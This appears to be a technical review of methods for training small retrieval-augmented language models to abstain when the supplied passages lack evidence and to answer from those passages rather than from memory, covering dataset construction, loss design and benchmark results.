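| Sato and colleagues | A passage about *Law & Order*; the Hayes passage | The Hayes and Bauer passages; the same two with another passage about Bauer's job |

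None of these methods reliably produces the harder case, where the Bauer passage remains and the Hayes passage is missing. Zhao and colleagues remove both passages. In Savkin and colleagues' method, the reader would probably copy "Counter Terrorist Unit" from the Bauer passage because no other unit is mentioned. That answer would match the original, so the example would not become an abstention. Sato and colleagues reject partial contexts that leak the answer. If their filter searches for the words of the answer, it will also reject a context that keeps only the Bauer passage.

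A model trained on such data could learn to abstain when it finds no plausible answer in the text, without learning to check whether the facts connect. Teaching it to check requires some abstention examples that contain the answer's words but lack the information connecting them to the question.

### How many examples should be abstentions

Abstentions make up half of the examples in the chains by Sato and colleagues and about half of those by Zhao and colleagues. Savkin and colleagues have only about 43,000 in 3.25 million, or 1.3%. They also train on each example that combines several facts three times and on each single-passage example once. Abstentions therefore account for roughly 1–3% of what the model sees in training, depending on whether they are repeated too.

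Zhao and colleagues want an even split because their model learns from rewards. If most contexts were sufficient, it could get nearly as much reward by always answering as by judging the evidence. Savkin and colleagues instead use supervised fine-tuning with a small share of abstentions, and their models still abstain on most questions with missing evidence. A small share can therefore be enough when the training set is large. Theirs has 43,000 abstentions, several times the 4,800 that Sato and colleagues use.

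None of these studies varies only the share of examples without enough evidence. The version with unchanged search results comes closest, but it changed the contexts as well as the share. The best share probably also depends on how often search fails in the deployed system.

### When the label is wrong

The easiest way to label a context automatically is to search it for the answer, but a context can contain the answer without supporting it. Setiawan checked 200 contexts by hand that contained the recorded answer and were supposed to be sufficient. In 4%, the passages didn't support the answer, either because they mentioned it in the wrong relation or because they contradicted the dataset. In another 8%, the passages supported the answer, but the support was easy to miss.

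The error rate is probably higher when the passages come from a search and nobody has marked them as supporting. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) compared the two ways of labeling search results. A classifier trained to predict whether the search had found a needed fact was right 54.7% of the time with labels from string matching and 63.6% with labels from a language model. Neither version of the classifier had access to the passages, so this is only indirect evidence about the labels.

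#### A second route to the answer

Removing a marked passage doesn't make a question unanswerable if another passage contains the same fact. With the Bauer passage removed, a distractor about the series might still mention that its hero works for the Counter Terrorist Unit. The label would then train the model to abstain on a question it can answer. *FaithRL* (2026), a method for training models to reason from evidence, assumes that each question has only one chain of evidence and changes the target to "IDK" when that evidence is missing.

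In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption. They gave three strong models questions from the datasets that Sato and colleagues use, then removed one piece of marked support at a time and asked again. Average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 65.4% on MuSiQue, from 81.2% to 69.7% on HotpotQA, and from 88.6% to 74.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. After a removal, the models still correctly answered 73–83% of the questions they had got right with all the evidence.

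A model can reach the answer by using another passage, remembering it, or guessing from a surface cue, such as the only name of the right type. The abstention label is wrong only if another passage establishes the answer. The test doesn't separate these three causes, so it doesn't show that most abstention labels from these datasets are wrong, and the true share of wrong labels is unknown.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions to close these routes. They replaced the names with invented ones and rewrote the evidence to match. They also added competing chains, which lead to a different answer if the model ignores a condition in the question. In the Hayes example, a competing chain could name the lead character of *Law & Order* and that character's police unit. The context would then mention two units, and the model would need the Hayes passage to choose between them.

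On 73 questions, removing a piece of supporting evidence originally reduced the models' correct answers by 23.3%. The reduction was 57.9% with invented names and rewritten evidence, and 91.3% when the competing chains were added as well. Questions like these would supply the hard abstention cases that the other constructions miss, but they may be too hard for small models to begin training on. GPT-4o, an older large model, answered 71.2% of the original questions correctly but only 16.4% of the fully rebuilt ones, even with all the evidence present.

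An easier precaution is to remove more text. When Franzone and colleagues created a context without evidence, they excluded every passage from the same part of the legal manual so that a neighboring passage couldn't supply the answer. This makes the label more likely to be correct, but it also removes some of the closest near misses.

#### A reader that is too weak

Savkin and colleagues treat a reader's failure to answer correctly as a sign that evidence is missing. But a reader that copies short spans can also fail because the question requires several steps, or because the reader writes the answer in a different form. A model trained on these mislabeled examples learns to abstain too often. One safeguard is to use only questions that the reader answers correctly with the full context, so that the removed text is the likely reason for any later failure. Savkin and colleagues don't describe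 such a check.

Qwen3.5-27B writes the reasoning for each training example. As another safeguard, its response is discarded if it gives an answer where the label calls for abstention. This can catch cases where the text was sufficient but the small reader failed to answer. It can't catch the opposite error, in which the small reader guesses the right answer from insufficient text, because that example never enters the abstention set.

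#### Answers the model already knows

Abstention is the correct label when the context lacks the answer, even if a model learned that answer in training. However, Qwen3.5-27B may be able to name Jack Bauer's unit without the passage, which would cause the filter to discard a valid abstention example. Over many examples, this could remove the well-known subjects on which a model most needs practice in not answering from its training data.

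Answerable examples also teach a model little about using supplied evidence if it has already memorized the answers, because it can produce the target replies without reading the passages. To prevent this, examples can use invented names or altered documents in which the same question has a different answer.

### Clues that give away a correct label

Even if every label is correct, a model may be able to predict the labels without judging the evidence. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents. A classifier that read only the question ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 98.2% of the time. Another classifier, which used only the number of words in the question and passage, reached a balanced accuracy of 95.3%, higher than the 91.6% and 86.8% reached by classifiers that read the activations of Qwen and Gemma.

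On SQuAD 2.0, simple text classifiers of this kind had a balanced accuracy of only 50.6–54.3%, little better than guessing. The difference shows why trainers should run such a test on their own data before training a language model on it. Pairing every question with both sufficient and insufficient evidence removes clues in the question about whether the evidence is sufficient. Keeping the number of passages fixed makes length much less of a clue, which it could otherwise be in chains that add text at each level.

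Editing a passage can leave clues too. When Setiawan's program replaced "National Broadcasting Company" with another name, the abbreviation "(NBC)" remained next to it. The same could happen in the Bauer passage, which gives the unit as "Counter Terrorist Unit (CTU)". If a trainer deletes only the full name, the abbreviation still answers the question, and the abstention label is wrong. Setiawan excluded passages containing any listed form of the answer from his distractors. This rule makes sense for contexts with no evidence, but applying it to every abstention example would also remove cases where the answer appears without its supporting link.

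In preference data, reply length can also be a clue. In the pairs by Franzone and colleagues where the evidence was missing, the preferred abstention averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answer 104. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs ranked 60.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 81.8% after training on a version with more balanced lengths. A 2-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, from 63.6% to 81.1%. The test pairs had also been balanced, which favors training on the balanced version.

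## Supervised fine-tuning on cited reasoning and on the point of sufficiency

The simplest way to train on these examples is supervised fine-tuning. If the target response is only the answer or the abstention phrase, the model has to find the relevant passages, connect them and identify any gaps before it writes its first word. Some trainers therefore use longer responses, in which the model works through the passages before answering. Others keep the response short and add terms to the loss (the error that training reduces) to mark the point where the evidence becomes sufficient.

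### Reasoning in a fixed format

*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents Pleias-RAG, two models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters that write their reasoning under fixed headings. The researchers assumed that a small model would do better with a set procedure than with free-form reasoning. The model analyzes a complex question, then the sources, and then drafts an answer, but if the question is simple, it gives a short answer right after analyzing the question. The claims in the final answer carry a source number and a quotation so that a reader can look them up.

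Savkin and colleagues adopted this format for OCC-RAG. Their published response to the question about Karen Hayes has five parts:

1. The *query analysis* lists what the model must find: the series with Hayes in it, the main character of that series, and that character's unit.
2. The *source analysis* goes through the passages by number. The first identifies the series as *24*, the second is about *Law & Order* and irrelevant, and the third describes Jack Bauer as the lead of *24* and a member of the Counter Terrorist Unit.
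3. The *reasoning* joins the first and third passages to reach the unit.
4. The *status* is a one-word verdict, "ANSWERABLE".
5. The *answer* is "Counter Terrorist Unit (CTU)".

Without the Bauer passage, a correct response would identify the series but not its main character, give the verdict "UNANSWERABLE", and end with "Not enough information".

The format helps because each word the model writes becomes input for the words after it. Once the model has written *24* in the source analysis, it can look for the lead of *24* instead of having to get from Hayes to the unit in one step.

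Savkin and colleagues added the verdict so that the model must choose to answer or abstain before it writes an answer. Pleias-RAG already had something similar, since its reasoning could include short reports on the question and the sources, with "infeasible" as one possible verdict. The new label's position probably limits its effect. It comes after the reasoning section has named the unit or stated what is missing, so it mostly records a decision the model has already made.

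### Quotations that don't support the answer

A quotation shows where a claim is supposed to come from, but the claim may not follow from it. Langlais and colleagues present two responses by their 350-million-parameter model as successes, but both have this problem.

The first question is about the 2011 population of the village that the A5117 road connects to Shotwick. The model mistakes the road number for a population and looks for a village with 5,117 inhabitants. It still finds the right village, Helsby, and the right figure, 4,972. But its answer gives both numbers as Helsby's population, and the quotation it cites for 5,117 only describes the road's route.

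The second question, in Italian, asks who first recorded the song that the Beatles chose over "If You've Got Trouble" for the film *Help!*. According to one source, the song was "Act Naturally", and according to another, Buck Owens and the Buckaroos recorded it first. The model wrongly gives Lennon and McCartney as the original artist, although one of the quotations in its answer names Buck Owens.

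This also casts some doubt on the scores, which Langlais and colleagues obtained by having Gemma 3 12B judge the answers. By its ratings, the small model fully or partly solved 407 of 864 questions that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had both failed. If the judge accepted the wrong answer about Lennon and McCartney, it probably accepted other wrong answers too.

A program can check whether a quotation appears in its source, as Langlais and colleagues did for their training data, but a person or another model has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. Savkin and colleagues describe their citations as grounded in literal quotes, but the source analysis in their published example mostly paraphrases the passages, which makes it difficult for a program to match them to the source.

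### Writing and filtering the traces

Both teams needed about three million reasoning traces, so they had larger models write them. Langlais and colleagues began with 4,000 traces from Gemma 3 27B and corrected or removed those with invented quotations or formatting errors. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the remaining traces and used it to write the full set. The smaller teacher was cheaper, and in their experience models of about this size are easier to control.

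The student's training loss stopped falling after a few billion tokens of less carefully designed traces, but was still falling after 16 billion tokens of the final ones. The student was therefore still getting better at predicting the final traces, although its answers may not have improved at the same rate.

Savkin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write all of their traces, because small models trained on its traces did best on a held-out set of questions. They turned off its built-in reasoning mode, which made generation more expensive without noticeably improving the student. They kept a trace only if it met these conditions:

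- It has all five sections.
- Its answer matches the recorded one. If the wording differs, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, has to accept the answer as equivalent.
- It abstains if the example calls for abstention.
- Its reasoning section is no longer than 1,256 tokens, and the trace contains no more than ten expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which signal second thoughts.

None of these conditions applies to the steps between the question and the answer. A trace that misreads a passage but reaches the right answer stays in the data, so the student learns to imitate the misreading. The A5117 response would be hard to catch with these conditions because it includes the correct population.

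### What the model learns from each example

Savkin and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had outperformed Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 in early runs with the same amount of compute. They call the process mid-training because it continues training a base model on a large corpus of about 9 billion tokens. They compute the loss only on the response, which matters because distractors alone make up 35–75% of the tokens, depending on the example type.

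This kind of loss normally gives every token in the response the same weight. The verdict in the Hayes example is one word among well over a hundred, so a wrong verdict adds no more to the loss than an equally unlikely word in the query analysis. The model is therefore trained far more on writing traces than on deciding whether the evidence is sufficient.

Savkin and colleagues changed the weight of whole examples by tripling those that combine several facts, which raised their share of the answerable examples from 13% to 32%. Accuracy improved on questions that combine facts, with no measurable loss on simpler ones. Starting with only simple examples and adding the harder ones later made no measurable difference.

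### Results for OCC-RAG

Savkin and colleagues compared their models with general-purpose ones of up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the Qwen3 models in their extended reasoning mode.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | TAT-QA | ConFiQA | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC-RAG 0.6B | 57.6 | 36.6 | 75.0 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
| OCC-RAG 1.7B | 60.9 | 38.2 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Pleias-RAG 1.2B | 48.5 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 37.3 | 21.9 |
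| Qwen3 0.6B | 41.8 | 17.2 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 | 30.7 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.1 | 41.5 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 43.9 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8 | 30.1 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.6 | 51.0 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 71.1 |

The HotpotQA and MuSiQue columns give the percentage of questions where the recorded answer appears in the model's reply. TAT-QA has questions about financial reports with tables, and its score measures word overlap between the reply and the recorded answer. ConFiQA supplies passages with altered facts, and its score counts answers that follow the passage. The last column counts replies containing "Not enough information" on MuSiQue questions whose supporting passages were replaced.

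OCC-RAG does best at following the passage. Both OCC-RAG models beat every other model in the comparison on ConFiQA, including those with 32 billion parameters. Larger models are still better at combining facts. Qwen3 4B beats both OCC-RAG models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and Gemma 3 27B is almost 13 points ahead of OCC-RAG 1.7B on MuSiQue. Qwen3 8B is also slightly better at abstaining. According to occ-ai's model card, *OCC-RAG-1.7B*, the training questions combine at most three steps, so the model was not trained on longer chains.

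Nearly tripling the size of OCC-RAG raised its score by 6 points on TAT-QA, but by only 1.6 on MuSiQue and 0.3 on abstention. With 2,417 abstention questions, a 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. An organization that mainly needs abstention would lose little by choosing the smaller model.

### What the training contributed

Much of the improvement in abstention seems to come from reasoning before answering, which Qwen3 could already do. On questions without evidence, Qwen3 0.6B correctly abstained 6.3% of the time when it replied directly and 70.0% in its reasoning mode. For Qwen3 1.7B, the rates were 54.7% and 82.8%. OCC-RAG's training raised the rate to about 87% at both sizes. Reasoning mode alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the difference between a direct reply and OCC-RAG at the smaller size, and more than that at the larger one. OCC-RAG probably uses less text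 than Qwen3's reasoning mode, given the length limit on its training traces.

The MuSiQue results also benefit from familiar material, because the training questions that combine facts came from passages in MuSiQue's training split. The test questions are different, but the passages are similar. At 1.7 billion parameters, OCC-RAG beats Qwen3's reasoning mode by 7.5 points on MuSiQue but shows no gain on HotpotQA. At 0.6 billion, it leads by 19.4 points on MuSiQue and 15.8 on HotpotQA, so the smaller model did learn something that carries over beyond MuSiQue. The abstention test also uses MuSiQue, so it's unclear how well OCC-RAG would abstain on an organization's own documents.

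Savkin and colleagues don't report how often the models abstain when the evidence is sufficient. On MuSiQue, 61.8% of the larger model's replies are counted as wrong, and these could be wrong answers or abstentions. ConFiQA gives a tighter limit on abstentions when the context is a single passage. OCC-RAG 1.7B follows the passage 81.4% of the time, so it abstains on at most 18.6% of the questions. The abstention rate could be higher with ten passages, most of them distractors.

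Balanced accuracy, here the average of the two MuSiQue columns, is 62.7% for OCC-RAG 1.7B, 62.8% for Qwen3 4B, 56.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 67.1% for Qwen3 8B. The training therefore made a 1.7-billion-parameter model about as good as one more than twice its size, on a dataset related to its training material. The gain is useful, but smaller than it looks from the abstention column alone.

It isn't clear which part of the training caused the improvement. Savkin and colleagues didn't train a version without the verdict, or one with only short answers as targets. Some of the improvement could come just from training on three million questions with distractors.

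The comparison with Pleias-RAG doesn't settle this either, because the two projects used different base models, questions and traces. It is also partly unfair to Pleias-RAG, whose full sentences and quotations score badly on word overlap. This probably explains much of its 8.4 on TAT-QA. The abstention test also checks for a phrase that Pleias-RAG was never trained to use. But on MuSiQue, a long reply counts as correct if it contains the answer anywhere, so the score of 15.0 there probably reflects a real weakness. Savkin and colleagues attribute it to a lack of training questions that require combining facts.

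Pleias-RAG's abstention examples have the same weakness as random passages. Langlais and colleagues replaced the question in about 5% of their examples with a random one unrelated to the passages. When someone asks who Magnus Carlsen's wife is and the passages cover his life but not his marriage, the model tends to summarize his biography. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that the released version still has this problem.

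They had more success with missing sources. When every training example had the same number of passages, the model handled shorter lists badly and might even invent the missing entries. They fixed this by removing between one and ten passages at random. They also shuffled the passages in half of the examples, because the passage the question was based on often came first and the model paid too much attention to it.

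### Earlier ways to mark uncertainty

The alternative to longer responses is a loss that acts directly on the choice between answering and abstaining. This approach has precursors in research on answering questions without documents, which aims to stop a model from answering beyond what it remembers.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first had a model answer every training question from memory. They then added a label to the correct answer for each question, "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. After fine-tuning on this text, the model gives an answer and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure.

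Average precision measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On this measure, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 to 17 points in three of four tests with a 13-billion-parameter model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.0, so there is little sign that the method helps small models.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, applied abstention to single tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to give the next correct token a probability of 1, even if the model lacks the knowledge to predict it. Their method, SEAL, adds a special rejection token. When the model fails to predict the correct token, SEAL moves part of the target probability to the rejection token, for example 0.3, and leaves 0.7 on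 the correct one. After training, a high rejection probability signals that the model is unsure of the next word. During generation, the model compares several possible continuations and penalizes those with high rejection probabilities.

When a model answers from supplied passages, the training label must depend on whether those passages are sufficient. R-Tuning would label a question "unsure" whenever the model gets it wrong, but a model can also get a question wrong when the evidence is sufficient. In that case, it should be trained to read the passages better rather than to abstain.

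### A loss for the point of sufficiency

Sato and colleagues train on their four-context chains, which run from unrelated and partial (abstain) to just sufficient and redundant (answer). For each context, numbered 0 to 3, they compare the probability of starting the answer with the probability of abstaining:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid c_i) - \log p(\text{abstain} \mid c_i)$$

In the simplest version, the first probability covers only the first token of the answer. The score is zero when the two probabilities are equal, positive when the model favors answering, and negative when it favors abstaining. The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

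The *level* loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct output for each context. The *pre-boundary* loss applies when the score for the unrelated or partial context isn't far enough below zero:

$$\max(0, s_0 + m) + \max(0, s_1 + m)$$

The margin $m$ sets how clear the preference has to be. The *flip* loss targets the two contexts on either side of the point of sufficiency:

$$\max(0, s_1 + m) + \max(0, m - s_2)$$

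It reaches zero only when the model clearly favors abstaining when the evidence is partial and answering once the missing fact is added. The *stability* loss is $\max(0, s_2 - s_3 - \delta)$, which applies when redundant text lowers the score by more than a tolerance $\delta$. The *recall* loss is $\max(0, m - s_{\text{qa}})$, where $s_{\text{qa}}$ is the score on an ordinary answerable question, and it keeps the model from learning to abstain in general. Each term can have its own margin, but one value is enough for an example.

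Suppose a model partway through training gives these probabilities for the Hayes question. The numbers are invented, and the example uses a margin of 1 and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Context | Probability of answering | Probability of abstaining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.02 | 0.90 | −3.81 |
| Partial | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Just sufficient | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Redundant | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

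The unrelated context adds nothing to the pre-boundary loss because its score is far below −1. The partial context adds 0.31 because its score only mildly favors abstaining. The flip loss is 0.61, the sum of two terms that each round to 0.31, because neither score next to the boundary meets the margin. The score falls by 0.92 from the just sufficient context to the redundant one, so the stability loss is 0.42. If an ordinary question has a score of 2, which strongly favors answering, the recall loss is zero.

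The partial context appears in both the pre-boundary loss and the flip loss, so both train the model to abstain there. The redundant context has no margin of its own and is affected only by the level loss and the stability loss, which limits the drop in score from the just sufficient context. The model can also reduce that drop by lowering its score on the just sufficient context. In this example, with equal weights, the flip loss pushes that score up exactly as hard as the stability loss pushes it down. The design therefore does more to prevent the model from answering too early than to keep it answering when more text is added.

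### Results for the boundary method

Sato and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B for 400 steps with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They compared their method with versions of SEAL and R-Tuning adapted to supplied context, and with ordinary training on only the sufficient contexts. All four methods used the same 2,400 questions.

| Method | Abstained before sufficiency | Answered when just sufficient | Stable with redundant text | Flip accuracy | Unsupported answers |
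|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary losses | 93.4% | 83.3% | 71.9% | 80.7% | 9.5% |
| Adapted SEAL | 92.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 10.1% |
| Adapted R-Tuning | 90.4% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 16.3% |
| Answers only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 65.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% |

Flip accuracy is the share of chains in which the first positive score comes at the just-sufficient context. The last column comes from a separate set of questions that lack sufficient evidence.

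The boundary losses scored 2.6 points higher on flip accuracy, but this overstates their advantage because the measure excludes everything after the first positive score. The invented example above would count as a success, even though the model goes back to abstaining when the context gets longer. The adapted SEAL scored 18.5 points higher on stability.

The two methods also make different mistakes. In chains where the boundary model answered when the evidence was just sufficient, it had abstained on both earlier contexts 97% of the time, compared with 84% for SEAL. But it failed to answer when the evidence was just sufficient in 16.7% of all chains, compared with 7.0% for SEAL. Averaging the first two columns gives about 88% for the boundary model and 93% for SEAL, so the ranking depends on whether early answers or missed answers matter more.

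The difference in unsupported answers is even smaller, at 0.6 points. The boundary method gave fewer of them on questions from HotpotQA (5.6% against 8.3%) and MuSiQue (4.2% against 5.2%) but more on 2WikiMultiHopQA (18.0% against 16.7%). Sato and colleagues say the remaining difficulty there is with contexts that name the right people or things but lack the connecting fact, which is the case the method was designed for.

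If the two methods' results were independent samples, reliably distinguishing 80.7% from 78.1% would take roughly 1,900 chains, and distinguishing 9.5% from 10.1% would take about 19,000 questions. Even with samples that large, another training run could reverse either difference, because the results come from a single run of one model. The methods also generate text differently. SEAL keeps four candidate replies and penalizes uncertain ones, while the boundary model uses less compute by taking the most likely token at each step.

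The comparison with SEAL is better evidence about the effect of the examples than about the effect of the losses. SEAL trained on the same four-level chains without a loss term for the point of sufficiency, and it did about as well overall. A model trained only on answers still gave unsupported answers at a rate of 77.8%, so most of the improvement comes from adding contexts in which the model should abstain. Sato and colleagues didn't remove their losses one at a time, so their results don't show whether the flip loss adds anything to the level loss.

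On ordinary answerable questions, the boundary method and SEAL both abstained about 23% of the time, although SEAL had missed only 7% of the just-sufficient contexts in the chains. Good results on short, carefully built contexts therefore don't guarantee good results on ordinary ones.

### What imitation can and cannot teach

A small model can learn from examples to go through the sources, combine the facts, and use a fixed phrase when something is missing. Imitation is less suited to teaching it to correct its own mistakes. The model only practices continuing a stronger model's text, so it sees no examples of how to recover from its own errors, such as mistaking a road number for a population figure.

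The loss also measures how closely the student predicts the target's words, and the student can reduce it substantially by learning the usual form of replies. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on template replies without reasoning. Compared with prompting, its correct abstentions rose from 42.2% to 67.3% on questions about research papers but fell from 60.8% to 44.1% on HotpotQA, where the model has to connect facts.

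## Keeping the answer tied to the text and not to memory

A model can cite the right passage and still answer from memory. With an ordinary document, the answer doesn't show which source the model used. A model that reads the Bauer passage and one that remembers *24* will both output "Counter Terrorist Unit".

When a model is trained on ordinary documents, the loss can be the same whether it reads them or answers from memory. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing two models. The first reads its documents and answers the training questions correctly. The second ignores the documents and gives the first model's answer to each question. If every question comes with only one document, the two models have the same outputs on all the training data, and so the same loss. This is true of fine-tuning on answers or reasoning traces, and of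 on-policy distillation. The proof no longer works once the same question also comes with a second document that supports a different answer, because a model that ignores documents must then get at least one of the two wrong.

A simple formula in the same paper shows how memory can stand in for reading. Let $u$ be how strongly memory favors an answer and $v$ how strongly the document does, and let the probability of the answer be $\sigma(u+v)$, with the same $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss. If someone edits the document to support a different answer, its pull reverses, and the probability of the old answer becomes $\sigma(u-v)$. Here are two possible models:

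| Memory $u$ | Document $v$ | Old answer, original document | Old answer, edited document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |

The first model relies mostly on the document and the second mostly on memory, but they perform equally well on the original document. Training on that document raises the sum of the two numbers but does not determine which of them grows.

### Testing with altered passages

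The usual test is to change a fact that the model probably knows, keep the question the same, and see which answer it gives. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConFiQA for this purpose. The researchers took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, so that models would be likely to know them. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 100 words around each fact, and a program then replaced the key name with another of the same type.

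One question asks for the currency of the country that the film *Gully Boy* comes from. The real answer is the Indian rupee, but the altered passage calls the film American, so the faithful answer is the US dollar. The edits can be clumsy. This passage now includes "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because the program also replaced "in", India's country code.

ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions each. In the first, the answer depends on a single fact that a program altered. In the second, the question links two to four facts, and the program altered one of them. In the third, the program altered all the linked facts.

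The memorization ratio measures how often a model sticks to the original answer:

$$M_R = \frac{P_o}{P_o + P_c}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of replies that give the original answer, and $P_c$ is the share that give the altered passage's answer without denying it or mentioning the original. On the single-fact questions, Llama 2 7B gave the original answer 25.6% of the time and the passage's answer 61.5% of the time, so its ratio is 25.6 / (25.6 + 61.5), or 29.4%. The other 12.9% of replies gave neither answer and don't affect the ratio. A model that abstained on nearly every question could therefore have a ratio of zero, so the ratio means little without $P_c$.

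Among the models that Bi and colleagues tested, newer and larger ones tended to have higher ratios. GPT-4o had the highest, at 82.5% on the single-fact questions and 94.8% on those where every linked fact was altered. Savkin and colleagues later measured far lower ratios. Averaged over the three sets, theirs were 9.2% for Qwen3-8B and 5.0% for OCC-RAG 1.7B, compared with 72.0% for Qwen2-7B in the earlier test. Newer models may be better at keeping to the text, but the two teams probably also used different prompts, which can have a very large effect.

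### Preference pairs from altered passages

Context-DPO uses the same kind of passage as training data for DPO. For each question, a program fills sentence templates with the altered facts to make the preferred response and with the real facts to make the rejected one. For *Gully Boy*, the preferred response says that the film originated from the United States, where the currency is the US dollar, and the rejected response says that it originated from India, where the currency is the Indian rupee. The two responses have the same structure and similar lengths, so length does little to help the model tell them apart.

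The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer on the single-fact questions.

| Model | Untrained | "Bob" prompt | Fine-tuned on preferred responses | Context-DPO | Memorization ratio, untrained | Memorization ratio, Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 29.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 55.3% | 15.4% |
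| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 65.4% | 13.5% |

The "Bob" prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion. It helped three of the four models considerably, though less than Context-DPO did. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the scores by at most 1.7 points. One likely reason is that the preferred and rejected responses share most of their words. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the responses, so training concentrates on the names that differ, whereas ordinary fine-tuning also trains the model on the shared words.

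OCC-RAG reached its low ratio through supervised fine-tuning alone, on about three million examples. Bi and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalize well enough for this purpose is therefore probably too broad.

The gains from Context-DPO carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, where the four models went from giving the passage's answer 51–61% of the time to 89–98%. The models also seem to have kept their knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions without passages, the share of questions on which they ranked the best answer first changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. On the hardest ConFiQA set, where every linked fact is false, the trained models still gave the passage's answer only 47–55% of the time.

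The preferred response in these pairs always gives an answer, so the model could learn to extract one from any passage, even when it should abstain. A trainer could add pairs in which the passage lacks the fact needed to answer and the preferred response is to abstain.

Ready-made training data of this kind also exists. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) offers 99,094 questions with altered passages, about half from SQuAD and half from TriviaQA. Its creators replaced the names automatically, and every example they audited passed their quality check. Setiawan used a similar process, but 13% of the 200 altered passages checked by hand were broken because the new name was of the wrong kind, so it's worth reading a sample before training on such data.

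### When models follow a passage against their memory

How much of this training a model needs depends on the model, the fact and the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters short false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about the same fact. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often.

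This is partly because small models have memorized less. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so the false statement didn't contradict anything they had memorized. A low memorization ratio in a small model is therefore weak evidence that it follows the text over its memory, unless someone has checked that it can give the real answers from memory.

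Rewording the question also changed the share of memorized answers by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B. Every model gave the memorized answer less often when a fluent passage supported the false claim than when a single sentence did. Training after the base model had no consistent effect. Qwen3 chat models gave the memorized answer 12.7 points less often than their base versions, while the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave it 20.9 points more often than theirs.

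Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five large models with single false sentences. Four of the models accepted the sentence at least 94% of the time, even for well-known facts. Models accepted it less often if they had already given their own answer in the conversation. In that case, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for famous ones.

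The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. All five models followed the document essentially every time when instructed to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found such an instruction less effective. They told models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the much larger GPT-5.2, to use only the passage. Every model still did worse when the passage contradicted what it had learned, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when the contradiction was implausible. Their questions often required some inference from the passage, whereas Jeripity Venkata's sentences stated the answer outright. Copying a false claim is probably easier for a model than reasoning from one, so an instruction may not be enough for questions that link several facts.

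### How distillation can weaken reading

Training can make a model rely more on memory even as it improves accuracy. Xu and colleagues showed this for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token. Their main student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The questions came from the QASPER dataset and were about research papers on natural language processing.

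The student was tested on papers in which the one fact that settles each answer had been edited. For example, a reported gain might change from 4.2 points to 2.4, or "improves" might become "degrades". Every sentence that depended on the fact was updated to match, and reviewers checked the test pairs before any model answered them. Another version of each paper had the decisive evidence deleted, so the right response was to abstain.

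| Training | Correct, original document | Correct, edited document | Kept the old answer | Abstained after deletion | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Short answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's reasoning traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
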